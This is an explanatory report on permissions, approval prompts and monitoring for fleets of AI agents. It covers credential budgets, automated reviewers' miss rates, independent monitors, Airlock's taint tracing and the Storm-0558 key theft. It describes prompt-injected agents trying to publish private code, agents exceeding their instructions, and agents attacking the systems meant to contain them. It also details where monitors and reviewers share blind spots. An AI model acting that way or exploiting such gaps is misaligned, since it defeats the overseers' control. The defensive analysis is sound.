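| 100 | Asks for a ninth private repository | The budget is too low, so the issuer asks the owner |
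| 101–121 | Asks for 21 more | The issuer adds them to the same question |
| 110 | Makes no new kind of request | The budget runs out and the issuer withdraws all eight loans |
| 125 | Asks again to open a pull request | The ceiling still forbids it |
| 130 | Waits for the owner | The question lapses without an answer |

The ceiling stopped the publication. A budget alone would have allowed the pull request at minute 96, when the assistant could already read several private repositories and had plenty of budget left. The budget did limit the assistant's access to private code to eight repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each.

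The second refusal came at minute 125, when the assistant no longer had access to any private repository but could still have had their contents in its context. The issuer therefore treats the whole session as having private data until somebody discards that context. This also hinders legitimate work, because a user who wants to move private code into a public repository has to approve an exception or have a trusted process clean the code first.

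Parkinson and colleagues produced the example with a short simulation, using numbers chosen to make the scheme's behaviour visible. The scheme is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that real agents would plan like the assistant in the build fix. The privilege labels in the ToolPrivBench experiments did make agents slower to pick powerful tools, which is mildly encouraging, but those labels were not tied to a budget.

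### Where the guarantees could fail

The scheme's guarantees rest on four assumptions:

- Every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer.
- The baseline itself obeys the ceiling.
- Somebody has correctly labelled which tools bring in untrusted text, reach sensitive data or communicate with the outside world.
- Credentials expire with their leases, and the issuer can revoke them within a known time.

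The first is the hardest to satisfy, because the issuer can count only the permissions it has issued. If a tool server keeps an old token that can write to every repository, the assistant can publish the private code through that server without borrowing any permissions. Parkinson and colleagues treat a sound count of effective authority as an open research question.

A labelling mistake can be just as serious, since the ceiling would have allowed the pull request if nobody had labelled it as public. The exposure limit is slightly too low when revocation is slow, because the agent keeps its access during the delay. The scheme also assumes that nobody has tampered with the issuer, the log or the resources' own checks, and that owners mean well.

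Even if all the assumptions hold, the limit applies to how much access the agent has and for how long. It does little to limit harm, since an agent can disclose a file in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one. An injected agent can also block legitimate work by wasting the budget.

Temporary permissions can turn back into standing access if the agent needs the same one every day. Parkinson and colleagues propose an audit to find such cases so that the owner can decide whether to add the permission to the baseline. The audit would also flag for removal any baseline permissions that the agent has stopped using.

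### What people approve

Many of these safeguards leave the final decision to a person. They work only if people refuse the requests that should be refused, and researchers can measure how often people do so.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%.

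A high approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped reading the requests. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfectly careful user approves 99% of requests. Judging whether approval works requires knowing what share of the dangerous requests people refuse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

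This is much stronger evidence of fatigue than the 93% figure, though it may exaggerate the problem. The testers were working on someone else's code in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own product.

People did better in an experiment that gave them fewer and clearer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action, each described in plain language, blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

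Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. In this group, 88% of participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Although nobody had requested the call, a traveller might well welcome it.

Prompts also fail when they don't show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, people had set the agent to proceed without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

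### Fewer prompts and sandboxes

To test asking less often, Yan had a second group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them during the day. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything individually. Yan's data don't show why, though setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is imperfect, because the rules determined which actions people saw, and Yan recruited some of the second group later, without random assignment.

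Batching may work better because it shows requests together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that someone who approves actions one at a time cannot see when the latest action completes a workflow they had forbidden. It proposes showing the user the combined consequence along with the exact action. In the coding example, the owner would have seen a single question about 22 private repositories, which looks very odd during a summary of public issues. Parkinson and colleagues want the issuer to write the explanation, since an injected instruction could dictate what the agent writes. They haven't tested whether owners would refuse.

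A sandbox can make many approval requests unnecessary by confining the agent to an environment where its mistakes do little damage. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and work that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. YoloFS, one of the systems compared in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), lets the agent change files freely in a staged copy and shows a summary of the changes, which can be undone. This works quite well for files, but it can't undo a sent email or a payment.

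### Automated reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode has a language model make most approval decisions. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, where injected text usually arrives. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reconsiders only what the first flagged.

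The second check reduces false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%. But it also increases the share of real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and was not stopped, from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

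| Test of the automated reviewer | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions at Anthropic | not applicable | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% | not applicable |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | not applicable |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | not reported |
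| 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation. It used tasks such as deleting old branches or cancelling a job, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target was not. Many of the misses occurred because auto mode doesn't review edits to files inside the project, and agents often used such edits when the expected command was unavailable. Auto mode still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that it did review.

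Ji and colleagues chose cases near the boundary of what the user had authorised, so 81% is a poor estimate for ordinary work. They also tested the system in spring 2026, before Anthropic gave the reviewer more context. After that change, the reviewer's miss rate on attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

Adding a person to the automated reviewer would have helped little in Anthropic's study. The reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six that it had allowed, so blocking a command if either objected would have raised the total to 943. A person who saw only the rare doubtful cases might do better, but when a model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants in Yan's third group, they approved 46% of them.

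Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

### The disagreement among US agencies

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, two US government officials disagreed about how constantly people should be involved in AI's work (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop as AI pursues its goals. He also stressed keeping personal and law enforcement information within agency networks.

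Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would instead let the tools do the work and report back, with restricted permissions and continuous monitoring, but he said he would not give an agent his own privileges. These were two officials' opinions, not formal agency policy.

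The figures support Rojas's position for routine work. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action when they approved everything. If each of the 200 agents at Ana's firm made 50 requests a day, answering them would take about 22 hours a day, which would occupy nearly three people full time. By the afternoon, each of them would have seen far more than 50 prompts, the point after which Anthropic's testers missed almost everything.

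Phogat's position is stronger for rare, irreversible actions. ISACA, a professional body for auditors and security managers, published an opinion piece proposing mandatory human approval for payments, password changes, large data transfers, mass deletions and changes to anyone's access. A firm might ask two administrators to approve access changes. For everything else, Rojas's approach depends on monitoring that detects a misbehaving agent in time to stop it.

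## Monitoring by several independent observers

Monitoring has to catch harm that permissions allow. If an agent pays Harlow Paper for goods that never arrived, or makes fifty payments just below its limit, every permission check passes and the damage appears only in the records.

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) records what people and coding agents did on a Harvard research cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. The agents worked under their users' accounts. They made files writable by everyone, turned off the checks that confirm a server's identity, and in one case started a server that exposed the cluster to the internet without a password. Some commands deleted everything in a folder named by a variable, and the variable was blank in 3.5% of uses, the same mistake as in the firm's nightly script. Forced deletions were 5.6 times as common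 per agent user as per human user, though the two groups may have been doing different work.

A monitor is a program that examines system activity and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The simplest arrangement is a single monitor run by the same administrators as everything else. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's account, can then switch it off or change its rules and records. A single monitor can also fall behind without being attacked. Agents on the Harvard cluster issued commands at 20.8 times the human rate, so a monitor designed for human activity might not keep up with them.

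### The runtime, the resource and the issuer

Ana's firm could put monitors in three places, each with a different view of the invoice agent's work on the ledger:

| Location | What a monitor there can record | What its record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's runtime | Ana's request, the text the agent read and every tool call it proposed | What a program does after the agent starts it, and anything that bypasses the runtime |
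| The ledger | Every change to the ledger, whichever program made it | Ana's request, and activity on other resources |
| The credential issuer | Which agents asked for access to what, across the whole firm | What they did with it, and any credential from another source |

Suppose Ana asks the agent to delete one duplicate bill and it deletes forty entries. The runtime's record shows the mismatch because it contains her request. The ledger's record shows only forty permitted deletions, which might be an ordinary month-end tidy-up. The issuer's record shows only a routine, temporary grant of write access.

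The issuer's record would be the most useful if thirty agents asked for the salary file within an hour, because each agent's own runtime would show only one unremarkable request. If somebody used a stolen credential from outside the firm to make a change, the change would appear in the ledger but not in any runtime's record. A mismatch like this is a good reason for an alarm, and a program can find it without judging whether the change looks suspicious.

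Records kept at the resource are the most necessary. A monitor that reads only the agent's commands would miss a deletion carried out by code in a test file, so Zheng and colleagues want checks beneath the agent, where programs request files and other resources from the operating system.

Those records are much less useful if they don't identify the agent. Because agents and people shared accounts at Harvard, Zheng and colleagues had to infer who did what. They attributed a process to an agent if a known agent program had started it, directly or through other processes, and to a person if it came from a terminal with no agent involved. They excluded everything else. Their fastest collector sampled the list of running processes five times a second, so it missed some very short ones. Separate accounts for agents would have made most of the inference unnecessary.

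### Local collectors and central analysis

Researchers were dividing up the work of monitoring long before language models. *DIDS (Distributed Intrusion Detection System)*, a 1991 paper, observes that networking computers gave outsiders more access and made intruders harder to detect. A person who moves between computers leaves evidence on each one that must be combined. DIDS therefore used a program on each computer and another on each local network to reduce the data and send reports to a central manager, which looked for connections between the reports.

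Haystack Labs, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the University of California, Davis developed DIDS with US Air Force funding. Heberlein (2012) recalls in *DIDS* that the Air Force eventually deployed his network monitor and a central director across its whole network under the name ASIM. As far as he knows, ASIM was the first intrusion detection system to operate on a global scale.

*Defending a Computer System using Autonomous Agents* (Crosbie and Spafford, 1994), from Purdue University, proposed replacing the usual single large monitoring program with many small, independent ones. *An Architecture for Intrusion Detection using Autonomous Agents* (Balasubramaniyan, Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues, 1998) developed this into a design called AAFID. The 1998 paper argued against relying on a central analyser because an intruder who crashes or slows it leaves the whole network unprotected,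 and because one analyser can process only a limited amount of data.

AAFID's "agents" are simple monitoring programs, here called collectors to avoid confusion. Its parts work together as follows:

1. A collector watches for one thing on one computer, such as an unusual number of remote logins in five minutes. It reports what it finds but has no authority to raise an alarm.
2. A transceiver on each computer starts and stops the collectors there, combines their reports and passes on a summary.
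3. A monitor receives summaries from several computers and can detect an intrusion that no single computer's data would reveal. It may report to a higher monitor.
4. The person in charge receives alarms and sends instructions through a monitor.

If one collector fails, the system loses only its reports and those of any collectors that depend on it. Failure higher up is more serious. Balasubramaniyan and colleagues acknowledge that when a monitor stops, all the transceivers it controls stop producing useful information. A second monitor could take over, but the two would need to keep their information consistent, and the design didn't specify how. It also didn't specify what each user could see. A prototype with about a dozen collectors showed that the parts could work together.

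Another design of the period had no central component. Each computer ran its own detector, and the detectors exchanged information about users who moved between computers. This removes the central point of failure, but Balasubramaniyan and colleagues found it unclear how anyone would update or reconfigure the detectors.

### Logs that reveal changes

Spreading out the collectors doesn't help if an administrator can rewrite what they recorded. A hash chain makes rewriting detectable. It relies on a hash function H, which turns any text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code. If eᵢ is the i-th entry in a log, its code is

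hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where ‖ means joining two texts end to end and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each code therefore depends on the new entry and on every entry before it:

| Entry | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 10:00, issuer lends agent 12 write access to the ledger | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁) |
| e₂ | 10:02, agent 12 deletes ledger entry 311 | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂) |
| e₃ | 10:15, loan to agent 12 expires | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃) |

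If an administrator changes "agent 12" to "agent 7" in the second entry, h₂ changes, and so does h₃. Anyone who saved the original h₃ can recompute the chain and see that the new value doesn't match. Unlike the macaroon's chain, this one needs no secret key, so an outsider can check it.

An administrator who controls the whole log could change an entry and recompute every later code, so that the altered chain looks consistent. Someone the administrator doesn't control must therefore keep copies of earlier codes. If the firm sends the latest code to an outside auditor every hour, nobody can secretly change entries more than an hour old. The auditor doesn't have to read the log unless there is a dispute.

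A hash chain can show that an entry has not been edited since it was recorded, but not that the entry was correct. If a faulty runtime records one deletion when the agent made forty, the chain preserves that error, but the ledger's own log would still show all forty.

### Certificate Transparency

Checking a chain means recomputing it entry by entry, which is slow when a log has billions of entries. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the web, uses a quicker method.

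When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. Browsers trust many of these authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then proposed that authorities record certificates in public logs, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari now reject public certificates without evidence that they were logged.

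These logs arrange their codes in a tree. Let a, b, c and d be the codes of four certificates, in the order they arrived. The code for the whole log, called its root, is

R₂ = H(a ‖ b) after two certificates, and

R₄ = H(R₂ ‖ H(c ‖ d)) after four.

Suppose an outsider saved R₂ yesterday. Today the log publishes R₄ with its digital signature and supplies H(c ‖ d). The outsider appends that code to the saved R₂, applies H and compares the result with R₄. If they match, the outsider knows, without downloading the first two certificates again, that they are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

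A similar calculation shows that a particular certificate is in the log. The outsider needs only d and R₂ to check c. The number of codes needed grows slowly with the size of the log, from about 20 for a million certificates to about 30 for a billion. Outsiders also need to compare the roots they received to confirm that the log is showing everyone the same history.

Certificate Transparency relies on a site's owner, or a service working for the owner, to search the logs for false certificates and object, because it doesn't prevent an authority from issuing them. A firm could record its agents' actions in the same kind of log and keep the entries private. Harlow Paper could then check that its payment was in the log without seeing anyone else's.

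### The arithmetic of three monitors

Even with reliable records, the firm must decide how many monitors have to object before it acts. Suppose its three monitors each miss 10% of bad actions and wrongly flag 2% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent.

If any one of the three observers can raise the alarm, a bad action goes undetected only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. The false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, because a good action avoids an alarm only if all three observers pass it.

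If two of the three monitors must agree, the firm misses a bad action when at least two monitors miss it. The probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The probability of a false alarm is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%.

The number of good actions makes the false alarms important. The firm's 200 agents might take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are bad:

| Rule | Bad actions missed | Good actions flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
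|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10% | 2% | 200 | 4% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 5.9% | 587 | 2% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.12% | 12 | 45% |

Requiring two monitors to agree results in fewer misses and fewer false alarms than using a single monitor. Letting any one monitor raise the alarm catches nearly everything, but people would have to review almost 600 false alarms a day and would probably soon treat them the way they treat approval prompts.

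These averages don't show that the two-monitor rule misses any harm visible from only one place, like the thirty requests for the salary file. If only the issuer's monitor can detect a problem, two monitors will never agree on it. Requiring agreement is sensible only among monitors that can all observe the action.

### When monitors share their mistakes

Monitors built on the same language model, or tested on the same examples, are likely to miss the same things. To see how much this matters, suppose that all three miss certain bad actions for a common reason and that their other misses are independent. Each still misses 10% overall:

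| Bad actions that all three miss for a common reason | Missed if any one may raise the alarm | Missed if two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the monitors share a blind spot covering just 1% of bad actions, the any-one rule misses about ten times as many bad actions as it would without the blind spot. In the last row, the monitors share all their misses, so the firm detects no more than it would with one monitor.

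Even a person and a language model can miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer had allowed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16. Some commands probably looked harmless to both the testers and the reviewer.

A firm can estimate how often its monitors miss the same actions by running them all on one set of known bad actions. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% should both miss about one action in 100. If they both miss the same eight in 100, the second catches only two of the ten that the first misses.

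Adding monitors that use different methods should help more than adding copies of the same monitor. Balasubramaniyan and colleagues distinguish detectors that look for known attack patterns from those that look for departures from normal behaviour. A simple rule that counts deletions per minute may be less accurate than a language model, but it won't misread an invoice, as the model might. The monitors should also use different data, because three that read the same log will all miss whatever it omits.

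### How Airlock follows bad data

By the time an alarm identifies a faulty agent, other agents may have used its output. Stopping only the faulty agent is then not enough, but stopping all of them wastes good work. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that tries to stop only the actions the bad data has reached.

Every host runs a background program called a daemon. Agents have no credentials for devices or for the messaging system, so their messages and outside actions all go through the daemon. It checks each one against the agent's permissions and records it in the host's journal. It checks device actions again at the moment of execution.

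The daemons also enforce a delegation tree. When agent p gives agent c a task, c's permissions for the task satisfy

Scope(c) ⊆ Grant(c) ∩ Scope(p)

where Grant(c) is the most the administrator allows agent c. This is the familiar narrowing of authority, with a time limit and a quota for each task. If an agent asks for something outside its scope or exceeds a limit, the daemon refuses the request or ends the task, and the journal entry can serve as an alarm.

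Agents on different branches of the tree may read the same file, so the tree doesn't show how information spreads. A central coordinator therefore collects the journals and builds a second graph, with an arrow from each output to every task that used it. When an alarm identifies a bad output, the coordinator marks it as tainted and follows the arrows. A task becomes tainted if it uses something already tainted, so a task that finished reading a file before the bad data arrived stays clean.

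This tracing can mark too much, because Airlock treats everything an agent received as used unless the agent declares which inputs it used. In a trial with three coding assistants, three writes based on out-of-date text led Airlock to mark 11 of the 22 entries on their shared message board.

The coordinator then tells the daemons what to stop. They can pause a task, hold back one message or planned action, or let a task continue while holding its output. They can also permanently revoke a permission or credential. Airlock has two ways of choosing among these:

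- Full quarantine, the default, pauses every tainted task and blocks its outside actions.
- The optimised cut looks for the least disruptive set of holds that separates the tainted tasks from every action the firm has chosen to protect.

The optimised cut counts a hold only if it should arrive in time, meaning that

t + β + L < d

where t is the present time, β a planning allowance of 50 milliseconds, L the time a host needs to apply the hold (400 milliseconds by default) and d the earliest moment the action could happen. Holds can take longer than planned, much as revocations can, so Airlock starts with wider holds where time is short. It lifts the temporary ones only after every host has confirmed the new holds and the coordinator has read the journals up to that point.

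### A wrong entry in a lighting schedule

Zhan and colleagues tested Airlock on a simulated household with three agents. A planner writes a schedule for the devices. An assistant reads the schedule, answers questions and sometimes switches a lamp. An automation agent controls two other devices and never reads the schedule. The planner's schedule contains a wrong entry, and the alarm comes 15 seconds after the assistant starts work.

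By then, in a typical run, 15 of the 81 tasks were tainted and the assistant had sent seven wrong lamp commands. Another 13 were still preventable, the first of them 7.6 seconds away. Hardly any of the preventable commands existed yet, so cancelling those already waiting would have achieved almost nothing. The averages after the alarm were:

| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Answers based on the wrong schedule | Automation commands completed |
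|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the planner's schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Optimised cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule came too late because the assistant already had it in memory. Both versions of Airlock protected the lamp without disturbing the automation agent, but the optimised cut left the assistant running, and it kept giving answers based on the wrong schedule. Zhan and colleagues had listed the lamp as protected and the answers as unprotected, so Airlock worked as configured, though a household that relied on those answers would have preferred the quarantine.

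The results were better in a physical test, where language models prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar with one corrupted booking. The model that read the corrupted booking treated it as correct every time. After the alarm, agents carried out 75 wrong actions in 20 runs without Airlock, on four of the models, and none with Airlock, on any of the six combinations of models. When the planner had read the corrupted booking, full quarantine stopped the assistant from answering any of its six questions, while the optimised cut let it answer five correctly.

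This test also had an independent record, because the software that controlled the lamps kept its own history. Zhan and colleagues compared that history with the daemons' journals. All 1,870 changes to the lamps had a matching journal entry, and none of the 704 commands that Airlock had held reached a lamp.

Airlock also compared well with the controls in A2A, Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents. Cancelling the faulty agent prevented all later harm in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent prevented all later harm in all 42 runs but saved none of the healthy work at risk. Both versions of Airlock also prevented all later harm in every run. Full quarantine typically preserved 83% of the healthy work at risk, and the optimised cut typically preserved 100%.

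Most of the benefit seems to come from tracing the data rather than from calculating which holds to place. A simpler version, which held tainted files and actions without pausing any tasks, also prevented all later harm in 54 runs and typically preserved 94% of the work. The optimised cut clearly outperformed full quarantine only when faulty agents were rapidly creating new tasks, in which case it preserved 100% of the work, compared with 54% under full quarantine.

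### Faults outside Airlock's tests

In the main tests, the researchers supplied the alarm, which correctly identified the source of the fault. In a separate test, Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faulty runs, usually within about 0.2 seconds, but in those runs the agents had exceeded their permissions or time limits. A corrupted booking breaks no such limit, so another monitor has to detect it. When the alarm identified only a later symptom, Airlock prevented further harm in 27 of 36 runs. The nine failures were all in one workflow, where the bad data had also spread along branches that the symptom didn't reveal.

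The guarantees cover agents that are faulty or misled by injected text, provided they don't try to defeat Airlock itself. The operating system, daemons, messaging system and coordinator must be trustworthy. Zhan and colleagues open with the Hugging Face intrusion, but the guarantees don't cover that case because the agents attacked the systems meant to contain them.

The coordinator is also still central, like the analyser in the systems that the Purdue researchers criticised. In a stress test with 63 agents, the journals reached the coordinator so late that only one of 22 runs avoided further harm. The delay was 52 to 91 seconds in the largest arrangement. Airlock never reported that it had contained a fault when it hadn't, though. Zhan and colleagues put the prototype's limit at roughly ten agents on three hosts, far short of the 200 agents at Ana's firm, and propose dividing the coordinator's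 work.

There is little other research to compare with these results. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies that attacked working agents and published their materials. Most of the evidence concerned single agents, and much less concerned complex groups of agents.

### Privacy, access and the power to stop agents

Useful monitoring records a lot about people. The runtime's record contains Ana's requests and the mail her agent read, and may contain secrets. Zheng and colleagues found 127 exposed API keys in about three weeks, and had the logs cleaned before anyone analysed them. A collector can protect privacy by keeping the text on its own machine and sending only a summary, such as the number of deletions, but the central monitor then cannot find anything the summary leaves out.

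A monitor that reads every mailbox, ledger and credential request has wider read access than any agent it watches, so an intruder who takes it over can read nearly everything in the firm. If it uses a language model, it is also open to prompt injection. It should therefore have no credentials that can change business data. The firm can reduce the risk further by letting each monitor read only one source and share only its alarms, though that makes some connections between sources harder to find.

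Somebody also needs the authority to act on an alarm. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff received an alarm about an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. Airlock's coordinator acts automatically, as it must when there are 7.6 seconds before the next wrong command. But a false alarm can then halt the payroll, and whoever controls the coordinator can stop every agent in the firm.

One solution is to require more agreement for more drastic actions. Any one monitor could pause an agent for two minutes, but revoking its access would take two monitors or a person. With 587 false alarms a day, each of the 200 agents would lose an average of about six minutes a day to pauses. That delay would matter little for sorting invoices, but it could matter a lot for an agent with a payment due before the bank closes.

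People also need a way to end an alarm. When the coding assistants in Airlock's trial read a tainted file to repair it, the alarm stayed active and Airlock recalculated its holds 23 times. Zhan and colleagues suggest letting someone declare a repaired file clean. That person could make a mistake or be dishonest, so the log should record who cleared the file.

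## Who controls the permission system

Most of the designs so far rely on one powerful component, such as Airlock's coordinator, Muruaga's gateway or the issuer in elastic least privilege. Ana's firm could abolish its superuser, give each of its 200 agents a narrow credential, and still have one program that can grant any permission to anyone. The administrator of that program would have the same power as the old superuser.

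### What each component could give away

A fleet of agents depends on at least seven components:

| Component | Its job | What an intruder who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Confirm which person or agent is calling | Log in as any of them |
| Policy store | Hold the rules on who may do what | Give any agent any permission |
| Credential issuer | Create credentials that the rules allow | Create credentials that the rules forbid |
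| Signing key | Mark credentials as genuine | Make valid credentials without using the issuer |
| Enforcement point | Allow or refuse each call | Let forbidden calls through |
| Audit log | Record requests, grants and changes | Hide any of these actions |
| Update system | Install new versions of the other components | Replace any of them with an altered version |

Stealing the signing key leaves the least evidence. An intruder who changes the policy store leaves an altered rule, and one who misuses the issuer will probably leave an entry in its log. But a thief with a copy of the key can make credentials on another computer, so the issuer has no record of them.

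Anyone who can use the update system to install a new version of the enforcement point can make it allow anything, so their effective authority includes everything it protects. The update system is easy to overlook because it grants no permissions itself.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In 2023, intruders used forged Microsoft tokens to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558, and investigators believe they were working for China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body of officials and outside specialists that investigated major incidents.

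Exchange Online is Microsoft's hosted email service. After a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a signed token, and the email service checks the signature on it. The attack took four steps:

1. Storm-0558 obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts.
2. It wrote tokens in the names of the people whose email it wanted, and signed them with the key.
3. The email service checked the signatures and accepted them, even for government mailboxes. A consumer key should not have worked there. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and enterprise keys in one common list, because customers had asked for it, and had not properly updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart.
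4. The service opened the mailboxes.

The key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account. Storm-0558 used them against 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes the group chose its targets selectively, partly to avoid detection, so the number of victims was small because of the group's caution rather than any limit on the key.

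Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently, until a major outage linked to that process led it to stop. It had no alert to warn staff that a key was too old. A less obvious drawback of central control is that when many customers depend on one component, a mistake in changing its key can disrupt them all, so staff have good reason to avoid changing it.

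The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023, a month after the first known access, through an alert it had written itself. The alert used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or devices, and realised on 26 June that someone was making tokens with its key. After Microsoft revoked the key, Storm-0558 almost immediately turned to phishing to get back in. Central control helped here because revoking one key protected every customer.

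Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses but still didn't know how the thieves had obtained the key when the Board reported. In September 2023 it had said the key probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon found that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, adds in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he has seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve since then.

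The Board recommended several measures that at least one large cloud provider already used:

| Measure | Effect on someone trying to forge tokens |
|---|---|
| Record every token when issuing it, and check the record when someone uses it | The service refuses a forged token because it has no record of it |
| Replace keys automatically, perhaps monthly | A stolen key soon stops working |
| Use a separate key for each customer | One stolen key exposes one customer |
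| Keep keys in isolated storage | The key is harder to steal |
| Add private details to genuine tokens | A forgery without them raises an alarm |
| Use the same software to check tokens everywhere | Services are less likely to omit a check |

Recording every token would have been the most direct defence, since it works even if nobody knows the key is missing. But it makes every service depend on the issuer's database, which brings back the delays and outages that signed tokens avoid. The Board also notes that recording tokens doesn't work for other companies' services that rely on the provider's logins.

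### Approval by two people

A firm can require a second person to approve every change to its permission system. Suppose Priya, an administrator at Ana's firm, wants to let the payroll agent read the contracts folder:

1. Priya submits the exact change and the number of the support request that explains it.
2. The system shows the change to Tom, another administrator, along with what the agent could do afterwards.
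3. Tom approves or refuses it from his own account and device.
4. The system applies exactly what Tom approved. Any later edit needs a new approval.
5. The log records the change, the reason and both names.

An attacker who steals Priya's login can no longer change permissions alone, and Tom may notice her mistakes. But the rule must also cover changes to the list of approvers. Otherwise, Priya could create a second account, add it as an approver and use it to approve her own requests. As with separation of duty, the system should also count any agent she controls as Priya.

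Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a book from Google, warn that an approval system has little value if social pressure keeps people from saying no. An engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, or someone standing beside their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer doubtful cases to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals.

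A more technical weakness is that everyone in a large company may use the same centrally managed type of workstation, so an attacker who can take over Priya's computer can probably take over Tom's too. For very risky operations, Barrett and colleagues recommend that the person making the request also confirm it on a specially secured phone. This helps if the workstations are compromised but not if the employee is dishonest, so a firm worried about both needs the phone and the second person.

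Another danger is a request that takes effect if nobody answers. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe an attacker who submits a request on a Friday with a two-hour limit, so it takes effect before anyone reviews it on Monday. They also warn that a summary such as "update customer record" can hide a direct change to a live database. They used generative AI to draw up their list of threats and had a specialist check it, so these failures are plausible rather than observed. The permission system can easily prevent both by refusing unanswered requests and showing the approver the exact change.

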